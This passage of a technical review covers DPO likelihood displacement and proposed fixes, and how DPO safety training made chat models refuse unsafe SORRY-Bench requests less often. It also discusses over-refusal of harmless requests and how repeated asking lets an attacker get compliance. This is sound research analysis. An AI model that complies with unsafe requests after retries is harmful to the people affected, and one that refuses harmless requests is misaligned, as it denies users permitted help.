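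With its default settings (τ = 0.005, α = 50), the 10th-percentile gate never falls below 0.44, so for very unlikely responses it behaves much like a fixed factor of that size. It nevertheless raised the likelihood of preferred responses slightly more than the geometric-mean gate, which can fall almost to zero. Running DPO-Shift with f fixed at about 0.5 would test whether sensitivity to each response's probability matters or whether a weaker downward push is enough.

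The gate can fail in two ways. When Mouiche and Bahi combined SFT on both responses with the geometric-mean gate and set τ to 0.03, the gate hardly activated on Pythia-410M and the preferred responses fell by 5.42. On LLaMA-7B, the same SFT followed by the 10th-percentile gate raised the rejected responses by 2.17. Once the gate is low enough, raising the preferred response also raises a similar rejected response.

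The evidence on answer quality is limited. When GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged the answers, the gated models beat their ungated counterparts in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent. But the comparisons all used the same 30 prompts, so the results are not independent, and each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Mouiche and Bahi leave standard benchmarks, human judgements and the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

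### Two directions and two weights

DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO differ from DPO only in how much weight they put on g_l. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show that the same is true much more widely. (This is a different group from the one that proposed ComPO.) For any loss that depends only on the two responses' log-probabilities, a gradient step is proportional to

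d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l

The model and the data fix the two directions, and the loss supplies only the weights d_w and d_l. When the inner product is positive, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise if

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ / ‖g_w‖² ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ ‖g_l‖² / ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

They call this range the disentanglement band. It generalises the gradient condition for both responses at once to any pair of weights. In the running example, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. It narrows as the gradients align. At a cosine of 0.99, with the gradient lengths unchanged, it would run only from 1.485 to 1.515.

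The formula puts remedies that look unrelated on a common scale.

| Loss | d_w / d_l |
|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | 1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term of weight η | 1 + η/c |
| DPOP, below the reference level | 1 + λ |
| SimPO | length of rejected response / length of preferred response |
| DPO-Shift | 1/f |
| Gate-DPO | 1/gate |

Chen and colleagues found in runs on several models that DPO and IPO often fell below the band, making both responses less likely, while CPO could go above it, making both more likely. DIL-BCE stayed inside more reliably. Its loss gives each response its own term, −log σ(log-ratio of preferred response) − log σ(−log-ratio of rejected response), and so resembles APO-zero. The weights on raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one start equal, but the second shrinks quickly as the rejected response becomes less likely. With the example's gradients, the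 preferred response would fall by less than 0.1 units before recovering. Separate terms don't guarantee staying inside the band, however, since DDRO also has them and left it on Pythia-2.8B.

Reward calibration leaves the value of the loss unchanged and rescales the two gradients so that d_w/d_l equals ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖. This ratio is the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale and lies inside the band for any cosine below one. In the example, the ratio is 1.5, so the preferred response rises by 0.8, the rejected one falls by 1.2 and the margin grows by 2.0, compared with 3 under DPO.

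The practical version is less exact. Measuring full gradients for every pair would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only the output layer or the last adapter layers (small added weights that some methods train instead of the whole model). It then smooths the ratios over recent steps because single pairs give noisy estimates. A smoothed ratio can be well inside the band on average but still miss it on a particular pair, most likely one of the closest pairs, whose bands are narrowest. The method increased Mistral-7B's training time only slightly, from 11 hours to about 11.4.

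Training entered the band more often with calibration. The effect of calibration on benchmark scores depended on how well the uncalibrated run had performed. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Loss | Mistral-7B, without | Mistral-7B, with | Qwen2.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
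| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is the most striking figure but probably the least informative. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7 per cent on ARC, where guessing among four options would give about 25. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks were identical to those of the collapsed DDRO run, yet it solved 37.6 per cent of GSM8K problems, as many as the healthy models. A single broken model is unlikely to produce this pattern of scores, so there may be a mistake in the evaluation or the table. Even if the scores are correct, calibration only rescued a failed run, bringing the model to the level of the other losses. On Qwen2.5-7B, where no run failed, most gains were under half a point.

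The evidence for calibration is somewhat better on Pythia-2.8B. Calibration raised DPO's ARC score from 34.0 to 37.1 and SimPO's from 32.6 to 37.0, though results on other benchmarks were mixed. On the open-ended AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the calibrated DPO model won 70.6 per cent of comparisons with its uncalibrated counterpart, and the calibrated DIL-BCE model won 51.4 per cent against its own. Calibration thus seems to help a loss whose weights are badly balanced and to do little for one already in the band.

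Like the gradient condition, the band applies only to the two responses in the pair, so a training run can stay within the band while probability lost by those responses moves to a harmful third response.

### Limiting how much probability may move

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, remove DPO's under-specification by adding a second requirement on the pair:

φ(π(y_w)) + φ(π(y_l)) = φ(π_ref(y_w)) + φ(π_ref(y_l))

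Here φ is any function that always increases or always decreases. The right-hand side never changes during training, so the two probabilities can't both fall. Since the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, the preferred response's probability must rise and the rejected one's must fall.

A small example shows how much φ matters. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, β is 1, and the loss is lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one.

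| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A solution without the constraint | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| With φ(x) = log x | 0.063 | 0.0032 |
| With φ(x) = x | 0.029 | 0.0014 |

(The paper's own example of a displaced solution, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of 5 instead of 20, apparently a slip.)

With φ(x) = x, the pair's total probability stays constant, so the preferred response gains what the rejected one loses. In the one-token example with "No" at 0.50, "Never" at 0.40 and "Yes" at 0.10, pushing "Never" down to 0.01 would raise "No" to 0.89 and leave "Yes" at 0.10. This would stop probability from moving to responses outside the pair, which DPOP and the gate do not address. The benefit disappears for long answers, because the pair's total probability is only about 10⁻²² and keeping it constant places no real limit on the rest of the distribution.

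The logarithmic version is easier to compute, since DPO already has the log-probabilities. It requires the preferred response to gain as much log-probability as the rejected one loses. With a margin of 30, the two log-ratios would have to be +15 and −15, so outcome B violates the constraint even though the preferred response has not lost probability. The constraint therefore pushes the model strongly to imitate preferred responses, which is a drawback when those responses are mediocre.

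In practice, Asadi and colleagues add the size of the violation to the DPO loss as a penalty with weight λ. The guarantee then holds only approximately, and engineers must also tune λ. With a squared penalty, the first step is the same as DPO's, because the violation starts at zero. Once the sum of the log-ratios has dropped, the penalty pushes up the log-probabilities of both responses. If the constraint held throughout in the constant-gradient example, a step that changes the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses by −1 and −4 under DPO would instead change them by +0.96 and −0.96, so the margin would grow about a third more slowly.

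The 2025 paper reports better MT-Bench results than DPO and several other methods on two datasets, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The published version, *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the constraint and again reports gains over DPO. It adds a deeper explanation of why the probabilities of both responses fall. The DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective, which penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. Under the best model for that objective, preferred and rejected responses both tend to lose probability.

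### Why the usual divergence lets both responses shrink

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, extend this explanation beyond the KL divergence. Write t for a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, so that log t is its log-ratio. An f-divergence applies some function f to t for every response and averages the results under the reference model. (This f is a function, unlike DPO-Shift's factor.) The KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t. With f′ for the slope of f, the corresponding preference loss is

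−log σ(β × [f′(t_w) − f′(t_l)])

For the KL divergence, f′(t) is log t + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

The argument that this loss tolerates displacement has three steps.

1. The derivation of the loss uses the penalty only at the two responses in the pair. An objective that penalises departures on every possible response and one that penalises them only on responses in the dataset therefore lead to the same loss.
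2. Under the second objective, moving probability to a response outside the dataset carries no penalty. If the best such response has reward r*, a response in the dataset with reward r keeps probability only up to the point where r − β × f′(t) equals r*.
3. If r is no higher than r*, then f′(t) must be zero or negative, and t lies at or below the point where f is smallest.

For t log t, that point is 1/e, or about 0.37. The probability of every response in the dataset, including the preferred one, then falls by a factor of at least e. The condition on r* is easy to meet because it requires only that some response outside the dataset be at least as good.

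If f is instead smallest at t = 1 or above, the argument no longer forces a response as good as r* to shrink. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They also prove that f need not be convex (curved upwards everywhere), as earlier work had required. For well-behaved functions it is enough that the slope goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, which ensures that the best model gives every response some probability. They choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which meets both conditions and is smallest at exactly 1. The resulting loss is SquaredPO:

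SquaredPO loss = −log σ(β × [log t_w / t_w − log t_l / t_l])

It looks like DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β/t, which grows as the response becomes less likely.

A factor of e is one unit of log-probability, but real runs lose ten or more, so the location of the minimum can't fully explain the drop. Solving the equation in the second step for different rewards shows what else changes.

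| Reward shortfall (r* − r), divided by β | Log-ratio with the KL divergence | Log-ratio with SquaredPO's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.57 |
| 5 | −6 | −1.33 |
| 20 | −21 | −2.21 |

SquaredPO reduces large falls in the preferred response's likelihood to small ones, because its penalty rises steeply as t approaches zero. But the likelihood still falls whenever a better answer exists outside the dataset.

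### SquaredPO on summaries

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four epochs with SquaredPO, with DPO and with χPO, a loss whose function is smallest at t = 0.57. All three runs used β = 0.01, a common value for DPO. They also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, on average, but by much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The difference was sharpest in later epochs. On TL;DR, 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. Most of that difference had appeared by the second epoch, when only 10.91 per cent fell again under SquaredPO. With the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the four-epoch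 figures were 35.57 and 1.64 per cent, so preferred responses do not always keep falling under DPO as consistently as they did on TL;DR. These percentages ignore the size of each change, so a response that lost 20 units in the first epoch and regained one in the second counts as having stopped falling.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the starting model's. The table gives win rates in per cent.

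| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

DPO became much worse with further training and SquaredPO didn't, which Pipano and colleagues present as robustness to overoptimisation. This is an advantage for anyone who can't tell when to stop training. However, a model that had learned nothing would score 50, and SquaredPO never got more than about a point above that. DPO after one epoch had the best result in the table, although its lead is within the error.

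After that first epoch, the three methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.2 per cent for SquaredPO, 29.3 for χPO and 29.6 for DPO, and MT-Bench scores were 7.924, 7.900 and 7.925, in the same order. Pipano and colleagues point out that they did not tune any settings for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning.

### A necessary condition is not a sufficient one

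Pipano and colleagues describe their condition on f as necessary for avoiding displacement and say they have not proved it sufficient. Their proof covers ideal solutions but not how training reaches them. Chen and colleagues' decomposition does cover this, and its result for SquaredPO is surprising. The table shows d_w/d_l at the start of training and again once the preferred response has lost one unit and the rejected response four. In the running example, the ratio would have to lie between 1.25 and 1.8.

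| Loss | At the start | After falls of 1 and 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| χPO | 1 | 1.34 |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 0.02 |

SquaredPO's separate β values increase the push on whichever response has fallen further, usually the rejected one. By this measure, SquaredPO does worse than DPO, while χPO moves into the band despite failing the condition on f. At a fixed margin, SquaredPO's loss can even be lower when both responses have fallen than when only the rejected one has. With β at 0.01, the loss is 0.11 when the chosen and rejected log-ratios are −1 and −4, and 0.44 when they are 0 and −3.

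SquaredPO probably limits displacement because training on a pair soon stops. The term log t / t grows so fast that the loss is almost zero once the rejected response has lost about five units. With the example's constant gradients, the preferred response would have lost about 2.6 by then. DPO with the same β would still be training on the pair at 85 per cent of its initial strength at a margin of 30, when the preferred response had lost 10. If training on other pairs lowers a preferred response below its rejected partner, SquaredPO also pushes it back up very strongly, which may explain the recoveries in the second epoch.

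This calculation covers one idealised pair, but it fits the measurements. The likelihood of preferred responses fell a little and then stabilised, and the win rate hardly moved after the first epoch. The calculation also suggests that DPO with a larger β, or IPO with a small target, would stop early too. The experiment did not include these controls, and comparing them with SquaredPO at the same final margin would show whether the new divergence adds anything.

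The evidence for all five proposals comes mainly from the people who made them. Asadi, Sabach, Pipano and Ghavamzadeh worked on both C2-DPO and SquaredPO. DPO-Shift is the only proposal that another of these groups has retested, and its effect on the preferred responses shrank to about one unit on a model with 410 million parameters. None of the models in these experiments had more than 13 billion parameters.

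## Which remedies keep a model refusing unsafe requests?

Tests of the newer losses have mostly measured log-probabilities, summaries and chat answers, which can all look good while a model becomes more willing to help with unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues measured refusals directly, after training two chat models with DPO solely to make them refuse more often. Plain DPO instead made them refuse less, and three remedies prevented this to different degrees.

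### The SORRY-Bench experiment

Razin and colleagues used 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, about 370 for training and 65 for testing. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two open chat models from 2024 that already refused most of the requests. This setup imitates the common situation where a developer wants to make a fairly safe model safer.

Each model answered every prompt twice. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose between them. Each model was then trained with DPO on its own pairs for one epoch, with β at 0.1. The table gives refusal rates on the training prompts, in per cent.

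| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| After DPO | 54.8 | 33.4 |

Refusal rates fell about as much on the test prompts as on the training prompts. Llama complied with about a quarter of the training prompts before DPO and two-thirds afterwards. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals, because the training wasn't designed to keep the models helpful.

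The training settings probably contributed to the size of the fall. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest one that left the loss lower than before training. That rate was 50 times the one in their UltraFeedback runs, so training at a lower rate might do less damage. The experiment is strong evidence that DPO on refusals can backfire, but weaker evidence of how badly it would backfire in a typical run.

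### Why pairs of two refusals do the damage

In over 70 per cent of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined both times and ended each refusal with the same offer to help with something else, but after DPO it wrote the email.

DPO learns from the difference between the two responses in a preference pair. When both are refusals, they differ mainly in wording, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair about whether to refuse. Training still pushes down the probability of the rejected refusal, which can make similar refusals less likely too. Because the pair contains no compliant answer, nothing in it pushes down the probability of compliance, which can rise as refusals become less likely.

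Ranking the refusals more carefully would probably not help. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of using PairRM.

Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered both models' refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. In a pair of two non-refusals, the preferred response itself complies with an unsafe request, so a remedy that makes preferred responses more likely would teach the model to comply.

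The published rates allow a rough estimate of how common each kind of pair was. The estimate assumes that exactly 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals, and that each model refused as often when generating the pairs as it did in the test before DPO.

| Share of pairs (estimated) | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 70% | 70% |
| One refusal, one non-refusal | 21% | 9% |
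| Two non-refusals | 9% | 21% |

The estimate is approximate, because the models generated the pairs at a higher sampling temperature (more randomly) than they used to answer the test. But it suggests that few pairs contained both a refusal and a compliant response, which is the contrast the training was supposed to teach.

### An SFT term, human-labelled pairs and filtering

The first remedy was an SFT term on the preferred responses. The second replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each with one refusal and one non-refusal, written by various other models and labelled by people. The third was the CHES filter, which kept only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores.

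Razin and colleagues plot the resulting refusal rates in a bar chart and describe them in the text without giving the values. The table combines that description with the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
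| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Surprisingly, the models trained on filtered data refused more often, even though displacement still occurred by the usual definition. Most of the remaining pairs probably contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, so the probability lost by one refusal could go to other refusals. Compared with filtering, adding the SFT term kept the log-probability of preferred responses much higher but led to fewer refusals. Choosing a remedy by that log-probability alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

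The SFT term may have had little room to improve on the starting models. By the estimate above, about 91 per cent of Gemma's preferred responses and 79 per cent of Llama's were refusals. A model that imitated these responses perfectly would refuse at about the same rate, which is only 10 points higher than before training for Gemma and 4 points higher for Llama. Removing the pairs with compliant preferred responses would raise these rates, but Razin and colleagues did not try the SFT term on data filtered this way.

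Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because the researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the term and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. That weight was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama.

Filtering also reduces the amount of training, which confounds the comparison. The filter keeps about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32, so an epoch on the filtered data takes at most one update, compared with about 12 on the full data. Less training could explain why refusals didn't collapse, although it can't explain why they rose. A run on a random 5 per cent of the pairs would separate the effect of less training from the effect of which pairs the filter selects.

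It is also unclear whether the CHES score was necessary. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. The models kept refusing unsafe requests when trained on at most 15 per cent of the data, or about 55 pairs, and the estimate above implies about 33 mixed pairs for Llama and 78 for Gemma. So the filter may have worked mainly by finding the mixed pairs, which the judge's labels had already identified. Razin and colleagues did not report a comparison with training on every mixed pair, which would not require computing scores.

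The gold pairs look like the best data of the three because they are all mixed and cover every prompt. But Razin and colleagues trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate, again the largest that was stable, which may account for some of the difference. The log-probability gains aren't directly comparable either, because other models wrote the gold responses, so they probably started out less likely and had more room to rise.

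### Refusals under other losses

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and again found that training made the models refuse less and that filtering reduced this effect. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 73.4 on Gemma and 65.9 on Llama, more than under DPO. IPO's limit on the margin gave little protection because τ was 0.01, which sets the target margin at 50. With an SFT term, the log-probability rose by 10.1 and 20.3, but the term needed a weight of 1,000 because the IPO loss is on a much larger scale. With filtering, it still fell by 45.9 and 29.2.

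A limited search found no replication by another group and no comparable refusal rates for DPOP, Cal-DPO, SimPO or the losses from 2025 and 2026 that target displacement. Pipano and colleagues, for instance, did not include refusals in their tests of SquaredPO.

Their formulas do suggest how they would behave on pairs of two refusals. SimPO should offer little protection, because two refusals are often about equally long. APO-down seems a particularly bad choice, because it is designed to make both responses less likely. DPOP and Cal-DPO should behave more like the SFT term, because they support the preferred response. They would share its weakness on pairs of two non-refusals, where the preferred response is harmful.

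Gate-DPO would probably act too late, because a refusal that the model has just generated starts with a high probability. With the default geometric-mean gate, a 30-token refusal whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 would have to lose about 48 units of log-probability before the gate was half closed. The preferred refusals in the SORRY-Bench runs lost about that much under plain DPO, and by then the refusal rates had collapsed.

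### Building safety pairs

These results suggest that each safety pair should contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Two published data pipelines use rules that would favour such pairs, although displacement is not the stated reason for either.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) scores every response for risk. It discards pairs whose scores are too close, which it describes as a weak or misleading signal, and pairs whose preferred response is still too risky. The first rule should remove most pairs of refusals, and the second should remove most pairs of compliant answers.

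The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule. The developers sampled several answers per prompt from their own models after SFT, and a judge model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 5. They used the best answer as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one, provided that the best scored above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the worst. This drops pairs of equally safe refusals, but a refusal rated 5 can still be paired with one rated 4. Requiring the rejected response to score below 3, for example, would exclude such pairs.

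The LLM-jp developers also excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid teaching the model to prefer a certain length. This rule could remove many of the most useful pairs from safety data, because a refusal is often one sentence and a compliant answer a full page. It would suit models that explain their refusals at length. Keeping the lengths close should also reduce the displacement that long rejected responses cause.

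No such rule can form a pair for a prompt the model always refuses, because sampling produces no compliant answer to reject. A developer can drop the prompt, reasoning that the model already handles it, or borrow a compliant answer from another model, as in the gold pairs. The model would rarely write the borrowed answers itself, so training against them risks squeezing, but the refusal rate did not fall in the gold runs.

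Safety pairs are usually a small part of a preference dataset, but Razin and colleagues tested them only on their own. If a developer ranked a mixed dataset by CHES score and kept the lowest few per cent, hardly any safety pairs might remain, so it seems safer to filter them separately. It is unknown whether training on ordinary chat pairs as well would soften or worsen the fall in refusals. The effect on models with more than eight billion parameters is also unknown.

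### Refusing harmless requests

Razin and colleagues did not measure general helpfulness or refusals of harmless requests, so the higher refusal rate after filtering may include some over-refusal. This could matter a great deal in practice. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, raising the refusal rate on unsafe requests from 75 to 95 per cent stops two more of them. If the refusal rate on harmless requests also rises from 2 to 7 per cent, the model refuses about 50 more harmless requests.

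*DOG-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way of selecting preference pairs for safety training, tests whether the trained models also refuse safe requests. It uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, and counts a partial refusal as half. It also runs MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check whether safety training has damaged unrelated abilities. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots refusals of harmful and benign prompts side by side for each model before training, after SFT and after DPO. Neither experiment compares remedies for displacement, but adding their checks to the SORRY-Bench comparison would show whether filtered DPO made the models better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones or just more likely to refuse in general.

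The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse attacks that look harmless but exploit the software tools a model can operate. It reports an average refusal rate, a majority-vote rate and a strict rate, which appears to count an attack as refused only when every sampled answer is a refusal. Before training, no model had a strict rate above 25 per cent, and the average rate was typically 4.1 times the strict rate. After DPO, the average was still 3.83 times the strict rate.

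If a model always refused or always complied with a given attack, the two rates would be equal. The gap shows that these models often refused an attack on one attempt and complied on another, and DPO hardly changed this. If a model refuses an unsafe request 90 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who asks ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting it to comply at least once.

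## What do the remedies cost when they are compared under equal conditions?

Most of the quality figures for these remedies come from the people who proposed them, and each group used its own models, data and judge. Estimating a remedy's drawbacks requires training the same model on the same dataset with several different losses. A few groups did this in 2025 and 2026, although displacement was seldom their main interest.

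### Why scores from separate papers cannot rank the remedies

*AlphaPO* (2025) and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) both report AlpacaEval 2 results for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback prompts with answers ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. SimPO's length-controlled win rate is 51.66 per cent in the first paper and 25.91 per cent in the second. The differences between losses within each paper are far smaller. SimPO beat DPO by 4.5 points in the first, and in the second it lost by 0.66 points to a new loss called CPO (unrelated to contrastive preference optimisation). Comparing DPO's 47.19 per cent from the first paper with SimPO's score from the second would wrongly suggest that SimPO is much worse than DPO.

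Changing only the judge may change how the methods rank. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated new answers from the models that Meng and colleagues released with SimPO, and had GPT-4.1 judge them. (This is a different group from the one behind Iterative RPO.) The table compares the two sets of length-controlled win rates, in per cent.

| | Llama 3 base, Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 base, GPT-4.1 | Mistral base, Meng and colleagues | Mistral base, GPT-4.1 |
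|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.2 | 3.73 | 8.4 | 2.39 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 5.89 | 11.8 | 5.45 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 9.37 | 15.1 | 5.14 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 6.77 | 21.5 | 4.30 |

SimPO fell from first place to behind DPO on both models without any retraining. Different settings for generating the answers may have contributed to the drop, and the Mistral differences under GPT-4.1 are within sampling error.

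Comparisons also depend on how well each loss is tuned. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched at least six values of β for each of eight losses. Across four combinations of model and data, the best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.05 for DPO and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 for Cal-DPO. A researcher who tunes a new loss but leaves the older ones at their defaults can easily give the new loss a lead of several points.

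The length of training can also affect how a remedy compares with DPO. Pipano and colleagues found that SquaredPO's summaries were significantly better than DPO's in direct comparisons only after two or more epochs, when DPO had begun to deteriorate.

### Twenty losses on one small model

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 other losses, using the same code, data and optimiser for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems. Li trained the model with each loss on five random seeds and tested the resulting models on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The table gives the results for the losses discussed in earlier sections. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the loss were no different from DPO.

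| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| APO (version not named) | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.318 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

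With 19 comparisons, about one p-value should fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and lowers it to 0.0026. By that standard, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point and that engineers can safely use plain DPO.

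That conclusion is too strong, because five seeds are too few to show that two losses are equally good. With a standard deviation of about 2 points, a loss's true advantage over DPO would have to be about 7 points for it to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the corrected threshold. Li claims 80 per cent power for an effect of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. Under the usual formula, five runs per loss would detect an effect that size only about a fifth of the time, even without the correction. The uncorrected 95 per cent intervals for ORPO and DPOP both run from a gain of about 1 point to about 7.

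ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO and CPO all do something to support the likelihood of the preferred response, and all four had a higher mean than DPO, which suggests that this support may help. But all four are compared with the same DPO baseline, whose mean has a standard error of about a point, so an unlucky set of DPO runs would make all four look better.

Because of a bug in the data-shuffling code, runs with different seeds saw the data in the same order, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Yet the paper reports a nonzero standard deviation in accuracy for every loss function, even though identically trained models should score the same when they always pick the most likely next token. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so its standard deviations and p-values deserve little trust.

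Li then fixed the fault and reran five methods with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.08 per cent, IPO 52.24 and SimPO 38.67. The worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points, which is better evidence for IPO than the main table. The rerun did not include ORPO, DPOP, Cal-DPO or CPO.

Li also used one setting per loss, described as the published default. For SimPO, Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas the best β in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat and summarisation runs was between 0.5 and 2. SimPO's target for the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses is the ratio of γ to β. At Li's settings the ratio is 5, so a typical token in the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected response to reach the target. At the more usual ratio of 0.5, it would have to be only 1.6 times as likely. Under Li's settings, SimPO's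 push to separate the responses would still be at 98 per cent of its initial strength in outcomes A and B of the two-outcome example. These settings may therefore explain much of SimPO's poor result.

Li reports that Cal-DPO's loss diverged, ending between 10 and 45. But if β was 0.1, the loss started at about 50.7, so those final values would mean slow progress. In either case, the run probably doesn't show Cal-DPO at its best, so this result also needs caution.

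Li did not report the log-probability of preferred responses for any loss, so the study can't show which losses prevented displacement or whether preventing it improved accuracy. The study also leaves out the simplest remedy, DPO with a fixed likelihood term.

### SimPO at seven billion parameters

In a separate comparison across model sizes, Li used LoRA to train the 7B model with five methods, which did not include any of the losses that support the preferred response. GSM8K accuracy depends on whether the test extracts the final answer with the strict rule, which accepts only the expected format, or the flexible rule, which also accepts others.

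| Training | Strict rule (%) | Flexible rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |

Under the strict rule, SimPO ranked last among the 1.5B models but first among the larger ones. Li attributes the reversal to model size and to SimPO's well-formatted answers. Under the flexible rule, it ranked fourth of five. A flexible score below the strict one means the flexible rule sometimes picked out the wrong number, so neither score measures arithmetic ability alone. SimPO's lead over DPO under the strict rule is only about 1.4 standard errors, and repeated seeds added no information because they gave identical scores. The reversal is a reason to distrust rankings from small models, but it is weak evidence that SimPO is the best choice for large ones.

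The differences almost vanished outside GSM8K. Five methods whose scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5B were within 0.54 points of each other on the harder MATH problems. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained 1.5B model's average was within 0.3 points of the original's. These results don't rule out damage elsewhere. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, routing accuracy collapsed even though an SFT term kept the preferred responses likely.

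### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several losses on a task where displacement should be severe. Their system, PVminerLLM2, reads messages from patients and lists what each part expresses. For example, when a patient asks who should make the call after a referral, it must mark "Do I call them" as active participation. It outputs structured text with a broad label (the code), a narrower label (the sub-code) and the words that support them.

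Each rejected response is the correct answer with a label swapped for one that the model often confuses with it, an item deleted or a false item added. The two responses in a pair are therefore nearly identical, and where a label is swapped, a long stretch of identical text follows it. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, training on such pairs should lower the probability of the preferred responses.

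The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Code | Sub-code | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
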